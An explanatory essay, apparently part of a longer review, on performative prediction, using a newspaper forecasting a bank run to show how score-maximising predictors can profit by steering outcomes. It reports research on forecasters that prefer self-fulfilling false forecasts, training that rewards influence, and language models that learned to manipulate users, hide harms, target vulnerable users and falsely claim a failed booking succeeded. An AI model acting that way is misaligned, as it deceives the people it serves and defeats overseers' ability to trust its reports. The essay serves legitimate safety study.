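| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.820 |
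| 1 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

The correct forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 score the same. A forecaster restricted to correct forecasts would never choose 0.6, but it would have no reason to prefer a calm bank to one that will probably suffer a run. The maximiser can also choose incorrect forecasts, and its best option is to announce that a run is certain. This overstates the risk by 5.4 percentage points, which lowers its score by less than 0.006, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which raises its score by 0.078. Retraining from a calm start would have left the newspaper's forecast at 0.1.

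The maximiser announces a certain run because it can get closer to certainty that way than by announcing that a run is impossible. There is still an 8.1 per cent chance of a run if the newspaper announces that one is impossible, but only a 5.4 per cent chance that the bank escapes if it announces that a run is certain. If the reaction function were the mirror image, with correct forecasts at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the maximiser would announce that a run was impossible, and the bank would be safer than at any correct forecast. The score doesn't measure whether a run is bad, so the choice depends on small details of how people react.

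Under the logarithmic rule, the best announcement is about 0.973, which makes the actual probability of a run 0.937. It is below 1 because this rule gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who announces 1 and turns out to be wrong. The depositors are still hardly better off, because forecasting a run scores higher (−0.252) than the best announcement at the calm end (about 0.055, which scores −0.301).

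All this assumes that the system compares every possible announcement. A system that accounted for its influence but adjusted its forecast only in small steps would behave differently. Starting from 0.1 under the quadratic rule, it would move down to 0.031 and stay there, telling readers that the risk is 3 per cent when it is really 8. The score has a local minimum at about 0.52, so the system would reach the run only if it started above that. From 0.55, it would climb to 1, whereas retraining from the same forecast would lead down to 0.1.

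### Why a correct forecast is rarely the best one

The best-scoring forecast can be false even when only one forecast is correct, so the problem doesn't depend on the bank example having three correct forecasts. To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues take any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability $p^*$ strictly between 0 and 1, and construct a reaction function whose only fixed point is $p^*$.

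Imagine readers who are so suggestible that whatever the newspaper announces becomes exactly true. Every forecast is then correct, and because $G$ is convex, some forecast $p'$ scores better than $p^*$. Now make the readers slightly less suggestible, so that

$$f(p) = (1 - \alpha)\,p + \alpha\,p^*$$

for some small $\alpha$. Only $p^*$ is still correct. The forecast $p'$ is now a little wrong, but the resulting loss shrinks to nothing as $\alpha$ does, while its original lead over $p^*$ stays the same size. If $\alpha$ is small enough, $p'$ still wins.

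One of the curves Oesterheld and colleagues draw shows how far the forecast that maximises expected score can be from the one that retraining reaches. The actual probability is $0.8 - 0.97\,(0.8 - p)$ for announcements $p$ up to 0.8, and 0.8 for anything higher. The only correct forecast is 0.8, which earns an expected quadratic score of 0.68. If the forecaster announces 0, the actual probability drops to 0.024 and the expected score rises to 0.952. The maximiser would therefore announce 0 and be wrong by only 2.4 percentage points. Retraining would move the forecast up towards 0.8, closing 3 per cent of the remaining gap each round. If the event is a bank run, depositors are much better off with the maximiser, even though its forecast is false and was chosen for its effects.

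At a correct forecast the error is zero, so a tiny misreport loses almost no score through inaccuracy. The forecaster's gain from influencing the outcome is proportional to $g(p)\,f'(p)$, its stake in the outcome times its influence. For a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 to be the best one, this product has to be zero. Either readers ignore small changes at exactly that point, or the forecaster has no stake there, which under the quadratic rule happens only at 0.5. Either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, from any distribution that doesn't concentrate on particular values and slopes, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and performatively optimal.

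This result is less serious than it sounds, because it counts a forecast as incorrect even if it is off by one part in a million. It also excludes forecasts of exactly 0 and 1, which can be more worrying. For example, retraining leads to a coin toss with the crowd that reacts slightly against lopsided forecasts. A maximiser would instead announce 0 or 1, and the announcement would come exactly true, giving it a perfect record but also making an uncertain event certain.

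### How wrong the forecasts get

For a single probability, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove on the error of a performatively optimal forecast is

$$|p - f(p)| \;\le\; \frac{|f'(p)|\;|g(p)|}{g'(p)}.$$

The numerator is the forecaster's influence times its stake. The denominator is the curvature of $G$, which determines how quickly a misreport lowers the expected score. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal. Under the quadratic rule the right-hand side is $|f'(p)|\,|p - \tfrac12|$, so the error is never more than half the steepest slope of the reaction function. Under the logarithmic rule it is at most about 0.22 times that slope.

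A quadratic maximiser with little influence makes only small errors and can do little damage. If raising the newspaper's forecast by one percentage point changes the real risk by at most a hundredth of a point, the maximiser's forecast is off by at most half a point. Moving the forecast from 0 to 100% would change the risk by at most one point.

The researchers also ran simulations to see how large the errors would be in practice. In the two-outcome version, the reaction function is a straight line with slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and they searched for the best quadratic forecast for different slopes and different positions of the fixed point. Up to a slope of 0.5, the worst error is as large as the bound allows, which at 0.5 means 25 percentage points. Beyond that it falls, because the actual probability follows the announcement more and more closely. With the fixed point at 0.6, the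 formula gives:

| Slope | Best announcement | Actual probability | Error | Shift from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The error is a poor measure of how much a forecaster has steered the outcome. The forecaster with the most influence is five times as accurate as the one in the middle row, although it has moved the outcome almost twice as far. Anyone who audited the two by accuracy alone would mistakenly trust the one that had steered more.

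The other simulation had five outcomes. The researchers drew 1,000 random linear reaction functions and excluded 52 because the search for the best forecast took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the announced and actual probabilities was 0.100, and half of the cases fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, so overstating one outcome by about seven percentage points and understating another by the same amount gives a distance of 0.1. On average, the best forecast was 0.152 away from the correct one.

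The error correlated more strongly with the position of the correct forecast (0.41) than with the strength of the readers' reaction (0.31). This fits the formula, since a forecaster has a bigger stake when the probabilities are lopsided.

The five-outcome simulation drew a separate random distribution for what would happen if the forecaster declared each outcome certain. This probably gives the forecaster far more power over the outcome than most published forecasts have. The simulation shows that errors of 5 to 10 points are ordinary with that much power, but I would not read these figures as estimates for real forecasts.

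### Changing the scoring rule

If the error depends on $g/g'$, a designer could look for a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. This works for two outcomes. With $G(p) = e^{Kp}/K$, the ratio is $1/K$ at every forecast, so the error is at most the steepest slope divided by $K$, and the designer can make $K$ as large as necessary.

Keeping errors small in this way creates very strange incentives. If the slope is at most 1 and the newspaper wants errors of no more than one percentage point, $K = 100$ is enough. But the rule then penalizes a small misreport about 17 million times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and hardly at all near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees small errors must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities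 than at others, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

An honest forecast can still favour one outcome. The exponential rule rewards high probabilities more than low ones, so it would lead the maximiser to a forecast near 0.9 for the bank. If the designer reversed the rule by replacing $p$ with $1 - p$, the best forecast would be near 0.1. The newspaper could therefore get a nearly honest forecast and a calm bank, but only because someone had decided in advance which outcome to reward. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) object to this kind of solution in general. They argue that if developers can specify which outcomes are desirable and reward predictions that bring them about, they are essentially building an agent and might as well not use a predictor.

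With three or more outcomes, even the strange rules fail. For example, suppose the only correct forecast for an election gives candidates A, B and C chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Voters dislike a lopsided race for second place, so each percentage point of difference between the forecasts for B and C raises A's chance by a quarter of a point and lowers B's and C's chances equally. The correct forecast has a quadratic score of 0.44. If the forecaster instead announces 0.65, 0.275 and 0.075, the actual chances become 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175, and its expected score rises to about 0.464. Its forecast for A is accurate, but it gains by lying about B and C because the lie makes A's victory more predictable.

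This manoeuvre is impossible with two outcomes, because the forecast can only move up or down. With three, the forecaster can move sideways, along a contour on which $G$ stays the same, while the readers' reaction moves the actual probabilities towards higher $G$. How much score the forecaster loses by misreporting in this way depends on how sharply the contour bends. No rule can make every contour bend sharply, because the contours of a convex function have to fit around one another. Oesterheld and colleagues use a nearly straight stretch of contour to show that for any proper rule, some reaction function makes the best-scoring forecast wrong. The error they prove unavoidable is small, though, at roughly 1.3 per cent of the steepest slope when the readers' influence is weak. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a scoring rule that keeps the error tolerable.

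Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't fix ordinary scoring rules either. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers forecasts of what will happen given how people respond, such as the course of Covid-19 with and without social distancing. If the forecast affects the outcome only through that response, a correct conditional forecast always exists, but ordinary proper scoring rules may not reward it. Suppose that a large outbreak has probability 0.3 with distancing and 0.98 without it, and that officials choose whichever option has the lower forecast. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the officials impose distancing and its expected quadratic score is 0.58. If it reports 0.99 with distancing and 0.98 without, they don't impose distancing, so the false number is never tested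 and the accurate one earns an expected score of 0.96.

A better score would keep the penalty for error and drop $G(q)$, the term that rewards predictability. Boeken and colleagues propose this as one of two remedies. They score the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the divergence between its forecast and the probabilities that the forecast brings about. Every correct forecast then gets the same score, and any other forecast does worse. A single yes-or-no outcome can't provide such an estimate for the squared error, because the error contains $q^2$ and the expected value of any score based on one outcome is linear in $q$. Two similar banks with independent outcomes under the same forecast would be enough. Even then, 0.1 and 0.9 would be tied, and something other than the score would have to decide between them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes scoring several predictors against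 each other.

### The most predictable world

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model that maximises its accuracy has an incentive to push the world towards highly stable states, because it can predict those best. Such states aren't generally good, they argue, since humans are easier to predict when they are dead than when they are alive. They think it is plausible that some models would maximise accuracy and that the result could be dangerous, but they don't claim that models generally will.

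The comparison between the living and the dead is hard to dispute, but it takes several more assumptions to conclude that a predictor would kill people. The bank example helps illustrate those assumptions.

Whatever forecast the newspaper prints, the probability of a run stays between about 0.08 and 0.95. A maximiser can only choose among the worlds that its possible outputs lead to, so if no number in the newspaper leads to mass death, the predictability of that world is irrelevant. The maximiser also has little left to gain. The quadratic score can't exceed 1 and its expected score is already 0.892, so complete control over the bank would add only 0.108. It could gain those points without hurting anyone. If the government guaranteed every deposit and nobody had any reason to withdraw, the outcome would be about as certain as if all the depositors were dead.

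A predictor gets the same score whether it makes an event certain in a horrible way or a harmless one. That is a good reason not to rely on the score for safety, but not a reason to expect the predictor to choose the horrible way. If it maximises its score, its choice would depend on what it can bring about most reliably with its available outputs.

The argument is also much stronger for a system that has to predict a large share of human behaviour, because removing the humans would simplify thousands of questions at once. Dead people are more predictable in everything they might have done, but a predictor scored only on forecasting a bank run gains nothing from knowing the rest of the depositors' behaviour.

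A predictor's gain from influencing the outcome also depends on how far ahead it counts its scores. If the question is whether there will be a bank run by Friday, the predictor gains only from effects that arrive by Friday. It gains more from a permanent change to the world if it also counts its scores on later questions. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a predictor could manipulate the world to get easier questions, and that a model might also try to influence how many questions people ask it. Whether it would gain from more questions or fewer depends on the scoring rule. With quadratic scoring, a predictor always expects a positive score from its best forecast, so one that adds up its scores would gain from more questions. Logarithmic scores are never positive, so the total is highest if nobody asks anything. A developer could reverse either preference by adding a constant to every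 score, which wouldn't change the best answer to any single question.

A predictor that optimises only for the current question can still be unsafe, because the question may be about the distant future. If someone asks for a description of the world in fifty years, the answer has fifty years to affect the world. And if the answer is a long text, a sufficiently capable maximiser would search all the texts it could write for the one with the most predictable result.

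Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people would stop this by refusing to carry out any plan that the predictor expects to end badly. First, the predicted future only has to look good to the people who read about it, and people are unlikely to be good judges of complicated situations far in the future. Second, a prediction that looks bad will sometimes come true anyway, because each person does best by going along with it. In their example, a model predicts a fall in the stock market. Everyone would prefer prices to rise, but anyone who believes the prediction should sell. Likewise, a depositor who reads that a run on the bank is certain is right to withdraw the money.

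*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It argues that where a predictor could cause harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many answers, such a pattern is very unlikely to arise by accident. The argument requires that training never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. A predictor that maximises its total score over many questions violates that condition, and any coordination among its answers would not be accidental. A predictor that maximises its score on each question separately has no reason to sacrifice one answer for another, which makes a long-running scheme much less likely, but it would still announce the bank run because that takes only one number.

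## When training and selection reward influence

The newspaper's system would earn a higher expected score by announcing that a bank run is certain, but this affects its forecasts only if some process compares scores and acts on them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. Retraining on past outcomes leaves the incentive to cause a bank run present but hidden. Another part of the development process can reveal it, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

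Four such processes matter for forecasters:

| Process | What it compares | Period | How influence enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on realised outcomes | Rewards for different answers | Until the question resolves | An answer that changed the outcome gets credit for the resulting score |
| Population-based training | Scores of systems that train in parallel | The interval between rounds of copying | A system that has made its own surroundings easier to predict gets copied |
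| Choosing among released versions | Average error after release | Weeks or months | A version whose readers became more predictable has a lower error |
| Commercial selection | Public track records | Years | Clients prefer forecasters whose forecasts came true, whatever the reason |

Reinforcement learning gives credit to single answers, while the other three give a whole system credit for everything that happened while it was running. The other three can therefore favour influence even if it doesn't affect any update inside the system.

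### Short-sighted learners in a population

Krueger and colleagues showed this with two small tests in which a learner can make its future easier by accepting a worse result now. In one, the learner predicts two numbers each round, both drawn from bell curves centred on zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for each. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it makes the other number exactly zero in the next round, so the learner can predict that number with certainty.

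A learner trained by gradient descent alone almost never made this sacrifice. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often did sacrifice current accuracy to make future predictions easier, even though the loss function had not changed.

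The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only their current reward, so they should have learned to defect. They did so without the outer loop, but when it was added, many learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying.

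The outer loop can favour cooperation without counting rewards from later rounds. Cooperation also emerged when the loop copied agents after every round, based only on that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a round ago, so it is now receiving the benefit. In their example of five cooperators, one agent switches to defection, comes top for a round and gets copied, but comes last in the next round. Selection could favour influence among forecasters in the same way, because today's scores already include the effects of yesterday's forecasts.

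Control experiments showed that a longer horizon and this correlation can each be enough to produce cooperation. When the outer loop was a reinforcement learner that maximised total reward over a set number of rounds, agents cooperated only if that number was greater than one. Another experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This required a contrived start, in which the first round was set up as if the agent had just cooperated, and the agent was given an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

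As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that makes its surroundings easier then leaves the benefit to the next learner to arrive, so the sacrifice no longer gives it an advantage over the others in the outer loop. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop, though with 10 learners and copying after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

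The remedy failed in a more realistic experiment. The researchers simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article, where a small neural network predicted what each visitor would click. Users became more loyal to the site when it put articles that interested them at the top, and their interest in a type of article grew whenever the site showed it. The researchers compared 20 recommenders that trained separately with 20 in a population that copied its most accurate members every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

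The population became accurate faster than the separate recommenders. Its users' interests also drifted sooner and further, and its mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that, the population caused less drift than separate recommenders of the same accuracy, so only fairly good predictors seem to have benefited from changing their audience.

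Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift in the population, and it made learning harder for the separate recommenders. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the site diverge and the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. The same problem would arise if the newspaper's publisher rotated forecasting systems among towns whose depositors had already learned to react differently.

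These experiments show that selection can reveal an incentive, but they provide little evidence about how often it does so in practice. The recommendation environment has drift built in, and selection only increased it. Population-based training also gives the outer loop unusual power, because it copies a learner's parameters as well as its settings.

### Choosing forecasters by their results

Developers can create a similar outer loop without calling it training. Suppose a publisher owns newspapers in many towns, each with a bank like the one in the running example. It assigns a different version of the forecasting system to each group of towns and, after a year, keeps the version with the lowest error. A version that correctly announces 0.6 has an expected quadratic score of 0.52, while one that correctly announces 0.9 scores 0.82. With only about 12 banks per version, that gap is twice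 its standard error. The publisher will therefore probably keep the version that causes more runs, even though nobody wanted them.

Smaller advantages are harder to select for. Announcing that a run is certain scores 0.072 more than correctly announcing a 0.1 chance of one, but the publisher would need roughly 340 banks per version for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Selection after release is therefore good at finding versions that make outcomes much more predictable, but with only a few dozen outcomes it would have trouble finding the version with the highest expected score.

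The publisher could instead print one version's forecasts and score all the versions on the same banks. No version would then gain from having an easier set of outcomes, but the comparison would favour whichever version the publisher had chosen to print, because its forecasts influence the outcomes. If the newspaper prints 0.9 while an unpublished version forecasts 0.1, the risk becomes 0.9, and the expected scores are 0.82 for the printed version and −0.46 for the other. If the newspaper had printed 0.1, the scores would be reversed.

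Clients who choose a forecasting company by its track record make a similar comparison over a longer period. A company that many people trust can have more influence on the outcome, which can improve its record and win it more trust. In the earlier linear example, a forecast of 0.6 would give the event a probability of 0.6. A company that maximises its score would score 0.52 if each extra point in its forecast moved the event's probability by 0.2 points, and 0.92 if it moved the probability by 0.9 points, even though it would know no more about the event in the second case.

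There is little evidence that commercial competition selects for predictors that exploit their influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* names economic competition as one way this could happen, but its experiments don't test it. It could happen only where clients' reactions to a forecast make the forecast more accurate. A company that forecasts rainfall can't improve its record this way, and a traffic forecaster may become less accurate as it gains clients, because they avoid the jams it predicts.

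Keeping influence out of a predictor therefore means watching how models are selected as well as how each one is trained. Bengio and colleagues design their predictor so that deployment outcomes neither generate training updates nor affect which later predictors are selected.

### Language models rewarded by their users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence that language models can learn to manipulate users when the reward depends on how those users react. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its latest conversations, with other language models playing the users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

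The case most like a performative forecast involved advice to simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Each user decided after hearing from the chatbot, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. During training, the chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead. Its reward depended on an action it had encouraged, much as the newspaper's score depends on withdrawals that its forecast has encouraged.

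In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error, which the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had another model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour depended on most users being easy to exploit. In therapy-like conversations, they had only 2 per cent of users reward the chatbot for encouraging, for example, drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were about the same as before. This kind of influence could be just as hard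 to see in a track record averaged over all users.

Adding ordinary safety data didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, though the models scored better on the standard tests. The researchers found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The simulated users explain much of the result. The researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour, and acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. A thumbs-up is also easier to get dishonestly than a good forecasting score, because a lie about a booking can please a user, while a lie about a bank run improves the score only if it changes the outcome. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried to optimise over as many as ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The experiment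 therefore supports the claim that reward can teach short-term influence over a reader, but not the idea that a predictor would make the world simpler over many years.

### How developers train current AI forecasters

Many leading AI forecasters were not specifically trained to forecast. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments so far has been to give an off-the-shelf language model a good system for gathering relevant information. Since 2025, however, several groups have trained models with reinforcement learning on real events.

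Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 synthetic ones. For each question, the model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability $p$. Its reward was the negative Brier score, $-(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On 1,265 later questions, an average of seven runs of their best model had an error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, and 0.151 for the market itself.

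These events had already happened when the model made its forecasts. If the model forecasts 0.9 instead of 0.1 for a bank run from last year, the number of people who withdrew their money doesn't change. The reaction function is flat, so the honest forecast has the highest expected reward. A stronger optimiser or a larger population of models would make no difference, because there is no influence for training to reward. Other people's earlier forecasts may have affected these events, but that is part of the history the model has to predict.

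This protects against rewards for influence, but not against other training errors. One method that Turtel and colleagues tried, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. They found that the division encouraged overconfidence. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6 and the model gives two answers, 0.6 and 1. The honest answer has the better expected reward, −0.24 against −0.40. But with only two answers, the division removes the size of the gap between their rewards, so training favours the answer that scores better more often. That answer is 1, which scores better 60 per cent of the time. In their experiment, 39.3 per cent of the GRPO model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 1, compared with 7.9 per cent without the division. A proper scoring rule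 can therefore stop rewarding honesty if the training method rescales its rewards.

Later systems vary this training method. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses a logarithmic score and samples four forecasts per event. It subtracts their average reward from each forecast's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) lets its model search for evidence on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with filters to exclude anything published after each question's cutoff date. *Curating the Future* generates questions from daily news and restricts the model to an offline collection of articles so that it can't look up the answers.

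Such leaks are hard to prevent, which gives developers a reason to switch to questions whose answers don't exist yet. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) argues that once an event has happened, a model with web access can look up the result instead of predicting it. Its system therefore stores forecasts, waits for the events, and trains on a new batch of results each round. This prevents the leaks, but it also removes the guarantee that the model's answers can't affect the outcomes it will be scored on.

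*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily version of this process. Every evening, the system selects 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a given range. A model searches the web and gives four separate answers to each question. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes negative Brier scores, and updates the model by GRPO. Three models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters generally improved over eight days of training.

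In this set-up, forecasts are stored until their outcomes are known. A forecast of the temperature in Dallas doesn't affect the temperature if nobody reads it, so asking about the future is not enough to reward influence. People also have to see the forecast and react in ways that affect the outcome before the forecast is scored.

Suppose the newspaper connected such a system to its front page. For one bank, the model gives four answers, 0.9 once and 0.6 three times. If the developers could test each answer on a separate, identical bank, 0.9 would have an expected reward of −0.09 and 0.6 would have −0.24. Training would then reinforce 0.9 because it makes the outcome more predictable. But there is only one bank, and all four answers are rewarded based on what happens to it. Whichever of the two values the newspaper prints will earn 0.09 more than the other on average.

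Subtracting the group's average therefore cancels the reward for predictability and leaves an advantage for whichever answer the newspaper prints. If the newspaper picks one of the four at random, the single forecast of 0.9 does worse than the others on average, because it is printed only a quarter of the time. A method that compares each reward with a prediction based on earlier rewards can still favor the 0.9. If the model usually earns about −0.24, a printed forecast of 0.9 earns 0.15 more than expected, and training reinforces it. Turtel and colleagues used ReMax, a method of this type, for their most accurate model. The choice of method doesn't matter for influence when the training questions are already resolved, but when the forecasts are published, it could determine whether the model learns to cause bank runs.

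A chatbot that gives many users private forecasts is closer to the case of separate banks. If each user asks about their own plans and acts on the answer, each answer has its own outcome. Training on those outcomes would reward the model for making its users more predictable, unless the training method compared answers within each user's situation.

Missing outcomes could also reward influence. Over five days, Han and colleagues' system couldn't retrieve an average of 35.65 per cent of outcomes in time, because some were reported late and some events were postponed or cancelled. It discarded those questions. If the forecasts were public, a forecast that caused an event to be postponed would disappear from the training data. A model could then look more accurate because outcomes that would have counted against it were missing.

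Han and colleagues' method of comparing models is a good precaution, however. They tested the original model and all eight daily checkpoints on the same 500 questions on the same day. If they had compared each checkpoint's score on its own day's questions, a later checkpoint could have looked better because the questions had become easier, by chance or through the influence of earlier forecasts.

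Some developers don't use outcomes as the reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses 680 questions for reinforcement learning, all of which resolved only after training had ended. It bases rewards on a rubric, a set of criteria for judging the work, so the model can't increase its reward by changing the event. It may be able to do so by impressing whoever or whatever applies the rubric, which is closer to the problem that Williams and colleagues studied. Han and colleagues object that rubrics reward a process instead of the accuracy developers want.

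### Paying for surprise

In the cases so far, a predictor benefits from its influence by making outcomes more predictable. Demski suggested that it could also benefit from surprising people. In his Predict-O-Matic story, an engineer worries that a machine designed to minimise prediction error might end up maximising it. Demski later explained that if you pay people to reduce the error of your predictions, as a prediction market does, you also pay them to create information that only they have, perhaps by making the world more chaotic.

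The bank shows how this could work. Suppose the newspaper currently forecasts 0.1 and pays anyone who improves on that forecast the difference in quadratic score. If the new forecast is $p$ and the final risk is $q$, the expected payment is

$$2\,(0.1 - q)^2 - 2\,(p - q)^2.$$

The event's predictability cancels out because both forecasts are scored on the same outcome. A trader who leaves the bank alone earns nothing. One who gets the newspaper to print 0.9 raises the risk to 0.9 and earns 1.28. Ordinary quadratic scoring would reward the trader equally in either case, so the whole gain comes from making the newspaper's old forecast wrong.

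But the trader earns more by creating a fairly certain outcome that the old forecast missed than by creating chaos. If it could turn the bank's fate into a coin toss and correctly forecast 0.5, it would earn only 0.32. One reader of Demski's story proposed a similar version, in which a predictor chooses self-fulfilling forecasts that its rivals don't expect. The world might become no less predictable to someone who had seen the winning forecast.

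Demski called the idea a speculative conjecture that occurred to him while writing, and thought any general principle would need additional assumptions. He accepted that the argument gives a predictor no reason to make every possible forecast bad, since it only has to make the current one worse than its own. He also saw problems with the reader's version, and concluded that the real situation was more complicated and that he didn't yet know how to think about it.

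Whether a predictor gains by changing the outcome depends largely on whether its rivals can predict the change. In the main proof of *Joint Scoring Rules*, every predictor has access to the true probabilities, and each has an expected score of zero in equilibrium. A predictor that changes the outcome gains nothing, because the others predict the change equally well. Demski's trader profits because the old forecast stays at 0.1 after the depositors start to react. If the newspaper let everyone revise their forecasts once the new number was public, and scored only the revised ones, most of that profit would disappear.

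Training that compares several answers from the same model has this feature too, because the model gives all its answers before anyone knows which one readers will see. If three answers are 0.1 and the newspaper prints a fourth that says 0.9, the printed answer beats the others by 0.64 in expected reward, whereas it would beat answers of 0.6 by only 0.09. The most surprising self-fulfilling answer gets the strongest reinforcement when printed, but it loses by just as much when the newspaper prints 0.1 instead. It would win on average only if the newspaper printed it more than half the time, which could happen if an editor preferred dramatic forecasts.

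## Whether a predictor would model itself and plan

In the cases so far, something outside the predictor compared scores and kept whatever had earned the higher one. The newspaper's system could also make the comparison itself, while working out a single forecast. Nobody would have to reward it for causing bank runs, but it would need to do several things:

- represent that depositors will read a forecast and react to it
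- identify that forecast as the number it is about to produce
- work out what would follow from different numbers, and choose between them on that basis
- count errors on later questions too, if it is to give up accuracy now for a more predictable bank later.

Any good model of the bank will include depositors who read the newspaper, so the dispute is mostly about the other abilities on the list. A system could have some of these abilities without the others.

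### The 2019 exchange over self-models

John_Maxwell argued in October 2019 that a prediction machine would by default treat itself as just another object in the world. Its model of the world might include a machine whose forecasts tend to come true, but nothing in the model would identify that machine as the one making the prediction. He called this dualism, and suspected that a predictor would have an "ego" only if someone wrote special code for it.

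Suppose the newspaper's system is a dualist and predicts that the paper will print 0.3. It calculates that the risk will then be 0.246 and outputs that number, which the paper prints instead. The system has in effect predicted that it would make a different prediction. Maxwell saw no contradiction in this, because the system never checks its output against the number it expected the paper to print. But if a careful stock analyst sees that publishing her column would make investors sell and so spoil her forecast, she looks for a column that would still be true after publication. Maxwell thought this search needed extra mechanisms that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

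He also saw a regress if the newspaper's forecast strongly affects the outcome. The system may then try to simulate whatever will produce the forecast, which is the system itself, so the simulation has to contain another simulation, and so on. A naive program would never finish, but a better one would stop at some depth and use a rougher model.

Giving up isn't necessarily harmless, as Maxwell noted in his follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. If the innermost simulation fails and the layer around it substitutes a guess, each further layer predicts how the world would react to the forecast inside it. For the bank, this is the retraining formula with layers in place of rounds, so the innermost guess determines which fixed point the forecast approaches. On the road where all drivers switch at the same threshold, the forecast would be 0.9 or 0.1 depending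 on whether the number of layers is odd or even. A system could therefore reach a fixed point through the regress before publishing anything.

Evan Hubinger objected to the dualism in the comments on Maxwell's first post. He argued that machine learning tends to find simple models. If the training data include enough information about the predictor that it has to form some model of itself, it then represents the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its description of that machinery. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both, and Hubinger took this sharing to be the ego that Maxwell thought would need special code.

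Maxwell replied that a learning algorithm doesn't automatically know its own code, just as having a brain doesn't give a person knowledge of neuroscience. A compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that the predictor needs to know its own outputs, not its code or weights, and that training produces nearly everything that determines those outputs in a system like GPT-2. They didn't reach agreement. Maxwell accepted that a predictor might be able to model itself unusually easily, but denied that this would make it aware of itself as an entity.

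Sharing machinery seems enough for a system to predict its own forecast well, but it is less clear that this makes the system treat the forecast as something it can set. A system that predicts what the newspaper will print by running its own procedure is still treating the forecast as a fact to predict, and may end up in the regress. To steer, it would have to compare several possible forecasts and find which one leads to the best score.

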